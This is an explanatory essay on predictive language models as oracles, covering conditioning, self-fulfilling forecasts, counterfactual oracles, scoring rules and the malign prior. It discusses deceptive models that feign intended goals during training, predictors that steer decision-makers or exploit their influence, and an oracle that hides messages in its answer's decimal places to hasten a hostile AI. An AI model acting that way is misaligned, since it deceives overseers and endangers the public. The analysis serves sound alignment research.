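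Hubinger and colleagues describe the model's information about the world as a network of hidden states, facts that the model never observes directly but that affect what it observes. For example, a security camera doesn't show the wall behind it, but the image would change if the wall fell down.

Prediction then has two steps. The model works back from the observation to the states of the world that could have produced it, and works forward from those states to what the camera would show next:

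P(text | observation) = Σ P(world | observation) × P(text | world, observation)

The sum covers every state of the world that the model treats as possible. Take the harbour notice cancelling tonight's ferry, and suppose that the model gives a storm a probability of 0.7 and a strike 0.3. If local news pages mention sandbags in 40 percent of storms and 1 percent of strikes, the probability that the next page mentions sandbags is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.28. (The figures are invented.)

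A model can also infer earlier events from later ones. If someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly there yesterday. What the model infers depends on what it has already learned. Hubinger and colleagues imagine telling a model that Evan Hubinger is leaving the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he is going home to his family, while one that has learned he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake. The person who wrote the prompt sees only the model's text, not which world it has inferred.

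### Asking for "a full solution"

Hubinger and colleagues tried the method on text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned with human feedback, and set it to always choose the most probable token. Given only the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there was unfortunately no single solution, then gave general advice on defining an AI system's goals. This is a reasonable prediction, since a page with that heading probably wouldn't contain a solution.

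Hubinger and colleagues then put "ARC Technical Report:" in front of the heading, referring to the Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. This time the model produced an introduction to a report that "presents a full solution to the AI alignment problem", with an outline of what the report would cover. They think this at least seems to be a real attempt, but the passage they print contains no part of a solution.

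Some invented figures show what the extra words might do. Imagine that a page with the original heading can be one of three kinds, and that each kind carries the words "ARC Technical Report" with a different frequency:

| Kind of page | Probability from the heading alone | How often it carries the extra words | Probability with the extra words |
|---|---|---|---|
| General essay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
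| Serious attempt | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Parody or fiction | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

For the serious attempt, the calculation is

(0.08 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.001 + 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.02) ≈ 0.75

Now suppose that one serious attempt in a thousand is correct, and that correct and mistaken attempts are equally likely to carry ARC's name. The probability of getting a correct solution rises about ninefold, from 0.00008 to 0.00075. But nearly all the serious attempts are still wrong, because the extra words don't favor correct attempts over mistaken ones.

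The weakness of what Hubinger and colleagues call an observation conditional is that a person can tell the model that a page claims to solve the problem, or that experts have endorsed it, but not that the solution works. Likewise, a person can give the model a picture of the diamond in the vault but can't specify that the diamond is really there.

More observations can help. "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be the title of an April Fools' joke or a real book, so Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding news coverage, technical reviews, cryptographically signed statements from researchers, and evidence that the page was online on days other than April 1. But the more likely explanation for a long list of remarkable observations may be that somebody wrote it as a prompt, and the model might then continue with more prompt. Hubinger and colleagues expect developers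 to solve this problem for commercial reasons, since a model that behaved this way would be of little use.

Their demonstration is also weaker than it looks, because the theory is about pre-trained models and text-davinci-003 had been trained further. When they tried the base model, davinci, it also treated the plain heading as unlikely to introduce a solution, but adding ARC's name did not seem to help. An earlier draft used a future date instead of ARC's name, but they removed that example after deciding the effect wasn't clearly real.

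### What the choice of a world adds to an oracle

A classical oracle asked how to make AI safe gives its own answer, whereas a conditioned predictor gives what a particular kind of writer, in a particular kind of world, would probably have said. The person asking has some choice over both the writer and the world. In a modest version of this, Hubinger and colleagues suggest repeatedly predicting a single researcher who slept well and is in a good mood, to get the work of many of that person's best days. They also distinguish this from training a model to imitate the researcher. There is no clear reason to expect an imitator to do better than the people it copies, whereas a predictor might produce the work of someone who never existed but plausibly could have.

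Conditioning changes where the answer comes from. In the oracle literature, boxes and lists of permitted answers limit what the system can send out, and the counterfactual oracle changes what the system gains by answering. A supporter of the restatement view can correctly reply that people could always ask an oracle a hypothetical question. But an ideal oracle would accept the hypothesis as stated, while a predictor gets only evidence for it and may assign more probability to another explanation of that evidence.

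*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, an earlier post written under Hubinger's mentorship, adds another advantage, which is that conditions sort outcomes by how likely they are rather than how good they are. If someone asks for a lot of paperclips, the model describes a person going to a shop and buying them, whereas an agent told to maximise paperclips might do something drastic. A careless request to a predictor therefore tends to produce something ordinary, but only while an ordinary explanation is available. If someone asks for work that no human is likely to produce, the most likely author may be another AI.

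### The future or an imagined present

The most tempting use of a predictor is to ask it for text from the future, such as what researchers will have posted in 2050 on the Alignment Forum, a website for work on AI safety. The model could predict how the world will develop until 2050 and what people will then write, or it could predict what somebody today would write under the heading "2050". Both predictions are consistent with training, because the training data contains nothing written after it was collected. The model has to infer the date of a text, as it does other hidden states.

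*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* expects a powerful model to take the first approach. If asked for the last public broadcast before an asteroid strike, the model would account for how society had changed by then and how long before the strike communications would fail. Hubinger and colleagues guessed that 2023 models mostly took the second approach. When they asked GPT-3.5 for text from a future date, it tended to use "today" to mean the actual present.

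They also showed text-davinci-002, another OpenAI model, excerpts from newspaper articles under various dates and asked whether they were authentic. It often accepted an article under an earlier date but rejected it under a date after 2022, even when nothing in the article pointed to a particular year. But it could also reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. The model also accepted a report of Democratic success in the midterm elections for years without midterms, and a report of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues concluded only tentatively that the model was treating future text as fiction.

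Evidence from 2025 and 2026 also supports this. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Google's Gemini 3 of the date. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’*, the model kept answering that it was still 2024 and treated his news articles and search screenshots as an attempt to trick it. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that when the same model was asked to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events, its written reasoning described the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario".

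*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) gives more examples, from February 2026. Gemini had access to Google Search, but its reasoning treated real news as satire, as forecasts, or as part of a test. It still nearly always reached a sensible answer. These are anecdotes about one heavily post-trained model, and a commenter on the post wonders whether the suspicion is a side effect of training it to resist malicious instructions hidden in text. But they show a difficulty for conditioning, which is that a model given a true observation from after its training data ends may reason from it as though somebody had made it up.

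*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence. It compares the probability that models give to "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will" after openings such as "In 1960 there". A model's implied present is the first year for which the past tense is no longer more likely. Across 13 base models, this was on average only ten months away from the end of the training data. So a base model seems to write from a particular time, roughly when its data stops.

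They then tried to change that time by telling a small model, OLMo2-1B, "The current year is" followed by each of 351 years between 1900 and 2250. After some training with instructions of this kind, the model named the right year in 94.6 percent of cases, but its verb tenses matched the new date in only 1.7 percent. When told that it was 2200, it would give the year as 2200 and still write about 2100 in the future tense. The best of the larger models they tested, a Qwen 3.5 model with 27 billion parameters, named the year correctly every time and got the tense right for 53.3 percent of the years. A 9-billion-parameter model from the same family got the tense right for only 1.1 percent.

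This finding counts against the predictive description, at least for models of this size. If a model inferred one hidden date and predicted everything from it, the stated year and the tense should change together. Naming the year may take little more than copying it from the instruction. But the test covers only tense, and a model could fail it and still make good forecasts.

Hubinger and colleagues thought that developers could train models to properly predict the future. They suggested, for example, presenting the training data in chronological order, so that the model always predicts text later than anything it has seen. This mostly gives the model practice at predicting a very short way ahead, and they were unsure how well that would carry over to predicting decades ahead. *Time-R1* (2025) took a similar approach, using reinforcement learning on 7,000 news articles from January to July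 2024 to train a model whose knowledge ended in 2023 to predict when events would happen. For August 2024 to February 2025, it used synthetic data instead of real news. A question about when something will happen has a right answer, so this training produces something closer to a classical oracle than to a model that continues documents from the future.

Another suggestion was to label training texts with their dates and web addresses. A person could then ask for a page with a future date and a trusted address. But labels are also observations, and anyone can fake one, so Hubinger and colleagues want developers to commit publicly to using only genuine labels in training.

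They don't say that predicting the future is better, since the future may contain dangerous AI systems whose writing nobody should read. But a model confined to the present can be asked only for things that could plausibly exist now. A finished solution to AI safety is so unlikely to exist now that the model may infer that something very strange produced it.

### Whether prediction is an easy goal to instil

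Choosing observations gives people control only if the model really is a predictor. An agent with plans of its own could make good predictions throughout training and then behave differently. Hubinger and colleagues' hope of avoiding this rests on prediction being a simple goal.

The argument assumes that training tends to favour simpler models. Any model that predicts text well needs a detailed picture of the world, which takes about the same amount of information whatever the model's goal is. A model that sincerely tries to satisfy human preferences must also specify those preferences, or at least where to find them in its picture of the world, and this could take a lot of information. A deceptive agent may be simpler, because it can have a short goal, such as having as many paperclips as possible, and work out for itself that pleasing its trainers will help. But the goal of giving the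 next token its correct probability is already about as short as a goal can be, so a deceptive agent would be little or no simpler than a model that sincerely pursues that goal.

The order in which a model learns things may also matter. A model might first learn a rough substitute for the intended goal and still have it when it learns what its trainers want. It would then have a reason to pretend to have the intended goal. If the intended goal is simple, training is more likely to correct the substitute before this happens.

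Hubinger and colleagues themselves object that a model meant to predict what a particular camera will show also needs a rule for what counts as its camera in unfamiliar situations. The shortest rule may be to consider every process that could have produced the data. Those processes include computer simulations, and a model that gave enough weight to the possibility of being in one might predict that whoever runs the simulation is about to alter the world. A rule such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022" avoids the problem but takes more information to specify. A deceptive agent could do without that rule and predict whatever brings it the most power. They reply that such an agent also needs a camera to track its own goal, such as a count of paperclips. They leave open which kind of camera is simpler, and suggest collecting training data as straightforwardly as possible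 to favor the honest predictor.

Another objection is that people make long-term plans, so a model that predicts people must contain the machinery for planning, and later training might lead the model to use that machinery for its own goals. A predictor might also search internally for a program to help with a hard prediction and find a harmful one. An agent with good values would want to avoid running that program, but a pure predictor has no such preference. Nobody can check predictions about a world that never existed against real outcomes, so a deceptive model could give false answers more freely. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* also says that the reasons for thinking prediction training in general won't produce a hidden optimiser are not strong.

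Hubinger and colleagues cannot measure the quantities that the simplicity argument compares, so the argument supports a ranking of goals better than an estimate of risk. They hope that interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could confirm that a given model is not deceptive. The simplicity argument does still separate a predictor from an oracle built to tell the truth. The training text shows what people wrote, and a goal that refers to the facts behind the text must also specify how to find them, so a truthful oracle should be harder to train than a predictor.

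### Finished answers and long research

janus and Hubinger and colleagues seem to disagree about how to get research out of a predictor. janus advises against asking for a finished article from the future, whereas Hubinger and colleagues want to show the model a researcher starting a project and then ask for the results a year later. The model would have to fill in the hidden year, including whatever the researcher found out.

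The disagreement arises partly because janus's advice is for models of limited power, while Hubinger and colleagues describe a very capable model. They concede that real models will fall short of it. They are close to janus on chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and they think it highly likely that people will need it. In their view, it makes the model more likely to predict a good reasoner, and it gives the model more computation to work with by dividing a hard prediction into easier ones.

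The two sides differ more over what the steps should be. Hubinger and colleagues add to janus's process of inquiry the requirement that the reasoner at every step be trustworthy and preferably human. They admit that a language model has different strengths and weaknesses from a person, so the way a person would divide up a problem may suit the model badly. If the prompt instead describes a reasoner with the model's strengths and weaknesses, the model may infer that the reasoner is an AI.

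"Conditioning Predictive Models" also cautions against using one prediction as the starting point for the next. A year's worth of research that appears overnight is much less likely than the same research after a year of work, so each round would start from a less plausible observation than the last. The paper favors many separate predictions, each from a plausible starting point. janus, by contrast, thinks GPT is most powerful when it can keep building on its earlier output.

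Hubinger and colleagues come close to agreeing with janus on their own example. They advise against asking for "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" until a model is capable of producing one, because asking for more than the model can do makes it more likely to predict text written by an AI, without improving the research. They suggest conditioning the model on less and less likely observations, measuring the quality of the results, and stopping when it no longer improves.

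## Whether the newer descriptions answer the problem of self-fulfilling predictions

Choosing the right observation to condition on gives a person some control over which world a model predicts, but the prediction may still change that world once somebody reads it. If a newspaper asks a model for next month's financial news and prints the answer, the news may turn out differently. This objection predates conditioning and applies even to a perfectly boxed oracle.

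By 2019 the objection covered machines much like language models. Paul Christiano had asked Stuart Armstrong whether the counterfactual oracle needed a reward for correct answers or could simply predict the next item in a sequence. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) replied that a sequence predictor would work as long as it kept the counterfactual part of the design. Without that part, its predictions would be released into the world, and it would in effect be searching for self-confirming ones.

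Later that year, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* used a story about a prediction machine to explore partial agency, an idea that Demski, who wrote it, connected with oracle AI. As Rubi and Johannes use the term, a system with partial agency optimises its predictions in some directions but not others. For example, it might adjust its predictions to fit the world without trying to adjust the world to fit its predictions. The main dispute is whether training produces a predictor of that kind.

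### A forecast of a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. A simpler version of the example, with invented figures, shows where the trouble comes from. Suppose that when the newspaper prints a probability p, the chance of a run becomes

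f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

Suppose a forecast of 0 leaves a 10 percent chance of a bank run, while a forecast of 1 frightens enough depositors to raise the chance to 90 percent. If the chance rises linearly between the two, publishing a forecast p makes the probability of a run f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. The forecast is still correct after people react to it only if f(p) = p, and the solution, or fixed point, is 0.5.

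Now suppose the newspaper scores the AI by squared error. The outcome counts as 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't, and the penalty is the square of the difference between the outcome and p. This is a proper scoring rule, so if forecasts had no effect on events the AI would do best by giving the true probability. Here the expected penalty is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))²

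On the right-hand side, f(p)(1 − f(p)) measures how uncertain the run is, and (p − f(p))² measures how inaccurate the forecast is.

| Printed forecast | Chance of a run after printing | Uncertainty | Inaccuracy | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.224 | 0.002 | 0.226 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.100 |

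The honest forecast of 0.5 gets the worst score of any possible forecast. The AI scores best by calling the run either impossible or certain, though both forecasts are off by ten percentage points. That error adds only 0.01 to the penalty, while making the outcome less uncertain lowers it by 0.16. The two forecasts score equally well, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer the one that calms depositors to the one that ruins the bank.

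The logarithmic loss used to train language models has a similar effect. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, so the best forecasts are about 0.04 and 0.96, but once those forecasts are made, the true probabilities are 0.13 and 0.87.

How much this matters depends on how strongly people react to the forecast. If the chance of a run were 0.27 + 0.1p, where p is the forecast, the fixed point would be 0.3. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error would be 0.275, and the true probability would then be 0.2975. Few people would notice the difference. In linear examples like this one, once the coefficient of p exceeds one half, the forecast that minimizes expected squared error is always 0 or 1.

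Hubinger and colleagues worry about what this would mean for a very capable predictor, because highly predictable worlds are not generally good ones. They point out that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. People would presumably refuse to carry out a plan if the predictor said it would end in disaster, so a self-fulfilling prediction usually has to look good to its readers. Hubinger and colleagues think this gives the predictor an incentive to search for futures that look good and are easy to predict. Rubi and Johannes are less alarmed, because the future only has to look good enough for people to go along with it. Some forecasts of bad outcomes would come true anyway. A depositor who reads that the bank will certainly fail is better off withdrawing, even though depositors as a group would be better off leaving their money in.

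An obvious response, rewarding the AI for forecasts that lead to good outcomes, would require its developers to specify which outcomes are good. They would also be building an agent, which people had hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong's remedy was the counterfactual oracle, which is scored only on the rare, random occasions when nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, a version of the paper that proposed the design, call these occasions erasures. An automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the answer. On all other occasions the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero and read the answer afterwards. The reward is therefore

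reward = E × score

where E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the chance of a bank run is 0.3 if the newspaper prints no forecast. (Printing a forecast of 0 would reassure people, so it would have a different effect from printing nothing.) If the oracle's answer is erased, the chance stays at 0.3 whatever the answer was. The oracle's expected squared error is then 0.21 for an answer of 0.3, 0.30 for an answer of 0, and 0.70 for an answer of 1, so it answers 0.3. If the newspaper prints this, the chance of a run becomes 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.34. The printed forecast is slightly too low, but its effect on the bank does not improve the oracle's score.

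Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the predictions, the companies' profits ranged from 25 down to 0 in steps of 1. When the public saw a prediction, the company's profit was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. So a company that would have made 6, and was predicted to make 6, made 7.8. The network learned only from erasures, the occasions when its prediction was hidden. Its error on erasures fell to zero, but its error on the predictions people read did not. A published forecast of 10.5 for that company would have been correct, but the training did not reward the network for finding it.

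Accepting this error makes the oracle safer, but the error can be large when people react strongly to the answer. The design also restricts what people can ask. If someone asks whether a medical treatment will work, the answer is useful only if somebody would test the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against putting the same question to another oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle could predict this and base its answer on a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes think operators would be tempted to ask another oracle anyway, perhaps by rephrasing the question, because they want an answer.

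Two counterfactual oracles can also undo each other's safeguards. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking one about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its own answer but people still read the other's. In the bank example, if one oracle gave 0.3, the other would predict 0.34, the first would then have to change its answer to 0.372, and they would settle only when both gave 0.5. Both answers would then be accurate, but at a fixed point that neither oracle would have reached alone. If there are several fixed points, nobody has chosen which one the oracles reach.

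The low-bandwidth oracle doesn't solve this problem. If it can answer only "run" or "no run", and depositors treat those answers like forecasts of 1 and 0, either answer will be right nine times out of ten. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the worst questions for this design are ones where an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely. They recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it.

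### What training on fixed text leaves open

A base model seems to have the same protection as a counterfactual oracle, without anyone having to hide its answers. The people who wrote its training text had not seen its predictions, so every training example is in a sense an erasure. janus answers the old objection in much the same way, arguing that because the model's outputs have no consequences during training, nothing there would lead it to form preferences about consequences.

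janus illustrates the effect of a different kind of training with a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates pictures and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. One such network always drew anime characters in poses that hid their hands. Hands are hard to draw, and the network could avoid them because it generated the pictures that were judged. A base model has no such control over its training text, which its developers choose. janus still lists "Will powerful models predict self-fulfilling prophecies?" among the open questions.

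Hubinger and colleagues explain why the question stays open. The training data gives a model no incentive to allow for its own influence, but it gives no incentive to ignore that influence either. There are no examples in which the model's prediction affected the outcome, and none in which it should have done so but didn't. The model could learn any of the following rules and have exactly the same training loss:

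| Rule | Forecast in past cases like the bank's | Forecast the newspaper will print |
|---|---|---|
| Give the chance of a run if no forecast appears | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Give a chance that will still be correct after publication | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Give the forecast with the lowest expected squared error | 0.3 | 0 or 1 |

Rubi and Johannes introduced the term "consequence-blind" for a predictor that ignores how its predictions relate to the world it is predicting. A model that follows the rule in the top row is consequence-blind, but we can't tell from a low training loss whether a model follows that rule or one of the others. A model could even learn the others from the training text, since people often write about how their own forecasts will affect events.

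Rubi and Johannes see some reason for optimism. All these rules require the model to estimate probabilities, but a model that maximises its score must do further calculations to decide what to report. Those calculations never improve the score in training, so the model may learn the simpler habit of reporting its estimate. This is a plausible reason to doubt that training would produce the rule in the bottom row. It helps less with the middle row, because a forecast of 0.5 is honest too. Rubi and Johannes give an example in which a forecast of either 80 percent or 30 percent would make itself true. A model that maximises its score would choose 80 percent, because the outcome is then less uncertain. An honest model would have no preference between them and would need some other way to choose.

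Having the model predict only an imaginary world doesn't help much either. Rubi and Johannes compare this to a person saying who would win a fight between Harry Potter and Superman. The question is about fiction, but the person may still choose an answer to impress their friends. Similarly, a counterfactual oracle could in principle predict a world without itself and still choose its words for their effect on the real world.

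Failing to recognise itself may not stop a predictor from making self-fulfilling predictions. Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied to Demski's parable with a machine that doesn't identify itself with the prediction machine in its model of the world. A sequel, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, points out that such a machine could still detect that a certain system's predictions always seem to come true. It might then work out what that system would predict and use this as evidence of what will happen. If that system is the machine itself, it can make a self-fulfilling prediction without recognising it as one.

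janus's argument also covers only training, and people choose among models after training them. Suppose the newspaper tries ten forecasting models for a year, prints all their forecasts, and keeps the one with the lowest error. If banks behave as in the example, a model that always says 0 or 1 will have an average error of about 0.10, while one that says 0.5 will have an error of 0.25. The newspaper will keep a model that pushes banks to extremes, although nobody trained it to do so. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists selection of this kind, including economic competition, among the ways such behaviour might arise without anyone training for it directly. Another is that a model searches over possible predictions internally and picks the one with the best expected score. (Hudson is the Rubi of *Underspecification of Oracle AI*.)

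### Predicting a world the answer cannot reach

If training doesn't settle whether a model is consequence-blind, users can try to ask only about worlds that its answers can't affect. Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to do this and have doubts about all of them.

Developers could try to avoid self-fulfilling predictions by conditioning the model on a world where nobody reads its output. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model may give more weight to unusual explanations for why its output goes unread. Hubinger and colleagues fear that it might assign a high probability to a deceptive AI having already taken over, which would make its predictions unsafe to use.

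Random non-reading is meant to make the condition less strange. People would commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator produced a certain result, and would then condition the model on that result. Hubinger and colleagues say this is closely related to the counterfactual oracle, but the mechanism differs. Armstrong's erasures determine what the oracle is rewarded for, whereas in the conditioned version a report of an erasure is only an observation given to the model, and it has more than one possible explanation.

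Some invented figures show the difficulty. Suppose the generator hides one answer in a thousand, and the model gives a probability of one in 100,000 to an AI having tampered with it so that it always hides the answer. After an observation that the answer is hidden, the probability of tampering is

0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.01

This is about a thousand times higher than before. If the generator hid one answer in ten, the probability would rise only to about one in 10,000, but people would lose a tenth of their answers. Another complication is that the simulated people might suspect they are in a simulation if they see an unlikely result that is convenient for an experimenter.

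Hubinger and colleagues regard other predictors as a more serious problem. Even if nobody reads this model's output, another model might predict what it would have said, and people might read that. They are generally pessimistic about relying on people to ignore the model's output, and they conclude that it probably has to predict a world with no powerful AI systems. Predicting such a world would also help keep the model from imitating a dangerous AI. A commenter on *Underspecification of Oracle AI* suggests the less drastic change of predicting a world where something like a law of nature stops anyone from ever reading an oracle's predictions. People there would have no reason to build a replacement oracle, and the world could otherwise be much like ours.

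Rubi and Johannes also suggest having the oracle predict what would happen if people read a forecast from a much simpler system instead of its own. If the simple system always puts the chance of a run on the bank at 0.3, the oracle predicts the chance after people read that figure, which is 0.34. When the newspaper prints 0.34, the true chance becomes 0.372. The oracle's answer is still slightly wrong, but it comes from one fixed calculation, with no search for a self-fulfilling forecast. Someone other than the oracle should choose the simple system.

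Another approach is to ask only about the past, since a prediction can't cause something that has happened. Questions could cover the months between the end of the training data and the building of the model, or an earlier period with some observation changed. Base models may be well suited to this. van Adrichem and colleagues found that they mostly write as though it were still about the time their data ends, which suggests that many of their predictions already concern a time before they existed. However, the test measured only verb tense, so it gives little evidence of what a model would do if it worked out the real date.

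Hubinger and colleagues see two further gaps in the approach. Because the model has evidence that it exists, every past it predicts may lead to its own construction, perhaps earlier than it really happened. The model may also use its own answer as evidence of how similar models will answer. If a rival newspaper uses a copy of the same model, an answer of 1 from one copy suggests an answer of 1 from the other, and the model might choose its answer based on the effects of both. Predicting the past is also of little use to a newspaper that wants to warn its readers about next month. It suits Hubinger and colleagues' main purpose better, because a research result may be just as valuable if the model predicts a past in which someone found it five years ago.

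Ideally, a model would be consequence-blind whatever anyone asks it. Hubinger and colleagues find this hard even to define, since a prediction can affect the world through its readers, other AIs, similar models, and the questions people ask next. Rubi and Johannes equate consequence-blindness with "lonely causal decision theory", which considers only direct causes and treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed. They don't know how to train a model to choose this way, and Hubinger and colleagues aren't sure that decision theory is the right way to describe a predictor at all.

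### Changing the score

One could also accept that predictions will affect events and look for a scoring rule that still rewards honesty. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule does this in general. For every such rule, there are situations with a single fixed point (a forecast that matches the probabilities that result from making it) in which some other forecast scores better, even when forecasts affect events only weakly. Under fairly mild assumptions, a best-scoring forecast that gives every outcome some probability is almost never a fixed point.

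They also give an upper limit on the inaccuracy. With squared error and two outcomes, the limit is the strength of the influence multiplied by the distance between the forecast and one half. In the bank example the limit is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, and the inaccuracy is 0.1. In the version where people react weakly, the limit is 0.1 × 0.225, or 0.0225, and the best-scoring forecast reaches it. In their simulations, errors larger than 5 to 10 percent were common.

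If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence on them has a known limit, a scoring rule can keep the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. A language model spreads its probability over a whole vocabulary at every token, so its ordinary training can't use this solution. Such a rule could still help with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the bank will suffer a run.

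Methods that never reward a model for its influence can also lead to fixed points. Suppose the newspaper retrains its model every month on recent outcomes, and each new model reports how often runs happened. Starting from 0.3, the forecasts will rise to 0.34, then 0.372, and eventually approach 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues find that several kinds of repeated training similarly end at or near fixed points. Their own version of the bank example has three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. With the same monthly retraining, forecasts that started just below 0.6 would drift down to 0.1, and forecasts that started just above it would drift up to 0.9. Each model in the series could be entirely consequence-blind, and their forecasts could still push the bank into a crisis. This affects base models too, because developers train new ones on text that people wrote after reading the output of older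 ones.

Hudson instead asks what would happen under each action the reader might take. A forecast affects the outcome by changing what people do, so one that already assumes their action has no further effect in this way. But the predictor can still influence which action they choose. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to lend to a bank, which will survive with probability 0.5 if the regulator lends and 0.25 otherwise. (The figures, but not the bank, come from an example that Hudson takes from earlier work on decision-making.) With a logarithmic score, where higher is better, an honest predictor persuades the regulator to lend and expects a score of −0.69. If it falsely says that the bank would have only a 0.2 chance with the loan, the regulator doesn't lend, and the predictor's expected score rises to −0.56 because the bank's fate is easier to predict without the loan.

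Hudson's solution scores each of two or more predictors by its own score minus the average score of the others. Making the outcome easier to predict raises every predictor's own score equally, so it no longer benefits any of them. The regulator judges each action by the more favourable forecast. If one predictor lies about the loan and another tells the truth, the regulator lends, and the liar's expected score is −0.92 − (−0.69), or about −0.22. If both lie, either can gain by telling the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no predictor can raise its expected score by changing only its own report, the regulator takes the action it would most prefer if it knew the truth. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition achieves that, so Hudson thinks the right incentives are unlikely to appear by accident.

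Hudson then tested this on small neural networks that predicted which of eight outcomes would follow each of eight actions. A simulated decision-maker used the predictions to choose an action. Without competition, the networks became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose, because their predictions steered it towards actions with predictable outcomes. Their accuracy over all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker stopped getting better results. With competition, both accuracy and results kept improving.

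A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to steer the decision-maker. Hudson retrained some of them by making two slightly different predictions from the same network compete. He retrained others without any reward for their influence, which is similar to training on historical data. Both methods reduced the steering, but competition reduced it faster and by more.

The second experiment gives janus's argument some support, since training without a reward for influence weakened the networks' habit of exploiting it. But these networks made the same kind of prediction throughout. A more capable model might be able to distinguish old records from questions whose answers people are about to read. If it exploited its influence only when answering those questions, training on old records would not correct that behavior. In the first experiment, Hudson deliberately built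 the effect on the decision-maker into the training signal, so the networks learned to exploit their influence because training rewarded it. Whether a language model trained on fixed text would start to do so without that reward remains open.

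## Whether a predictor can be kept from imitating dangerous AI systems

Hubinger and colleagues give another reason for having a predictor simulate a world with no powerful AI systems. The most likely author of exceptional research may be another AI, in which case a predictor asked for such research will predict what that AI would write. If the simulated AI is hostile, the research may be a trap, even though the predictor itself is not hostile.

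### Earlier versions of the objection

Paul Christiano made an abstract version of the argument in a 2016 blog post, which *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes and disputes. His argument concerns the universal prior, an idealised method of prediction that weights every computer program that could have produced the data so far. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. No computer can do the full calculation, but theorists use it as a standard for good prediction.

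Some short programs describe whole universes. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (the Solomonoff prior is another name for the universal prior) gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules and form very complicated patterns. If intelligent beings evolved in such a universe, the program would not have to describe them, because they would follow from the rules. These beings might look for places in other universes where somebody uses the universal prior to make important decisions. They could output exactly the data that this person has seen so far, then alter what comes next at a time they choose. Their program would have considerable weight because it is short and has matched all of the data up to that point.

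*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that beings inside a program can't compute the universal prior either, so they would have to study somebody who uses an approximation. A practical approximation would favour programs that run quickly, and a program that simulates a universe until life evolves is extremely slow. A commenter replies by analogy that one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust, and exploit this, without building a copy of the government.

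*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* finds no obvious logical flaw in Christiano's reasoning but argues that it relies on demanding assumptions about the hypothetical beings. Their universe has to be simple, life probably has to evolve there early, and they need plenty of computing power and a strong desire to influence other universes. The post tentatively concludes that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

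The debate over oracles produced a more concrete version of the problem in 2019. Suppose somebody asks a counterfactual oracle, which is scored only if nobody reads its answer, for the price of wheat in two days' time, and a hostile AI is going to take over the world tomorrow. If nobody reads the answer, the hostile AI could set the price of wheat to match it, giving the oracle a perfect score. In return, the answer would have to contain a message, perhaps in its last decimal places, that would lead people to build the hostile AI sooner if they did read it. An oracle consulted a day earlier could make the same bargain with the AI whose arrival the first oracle had brought forward, and so on back through time.

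Armstrong thought this was a hard problem with no clean solution. But the bargain works only if a hostile AI would have appeared anyway, so the bargain can hasten a disaster but not create one. The AI must also be willing to reward an oracle in its own world for a message that people read only in a different world. Oracles that predict only a few minutes ahead would make the bargain much harder to arrange.

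### What language models added

In the wheat example, the oracle has to be motivated by its score and strike a bargain to get it. A language model needs no such motive to write like a hostile AI, because its ordinary task is to predict what various authors would write. AI systems have already written some of its training text.

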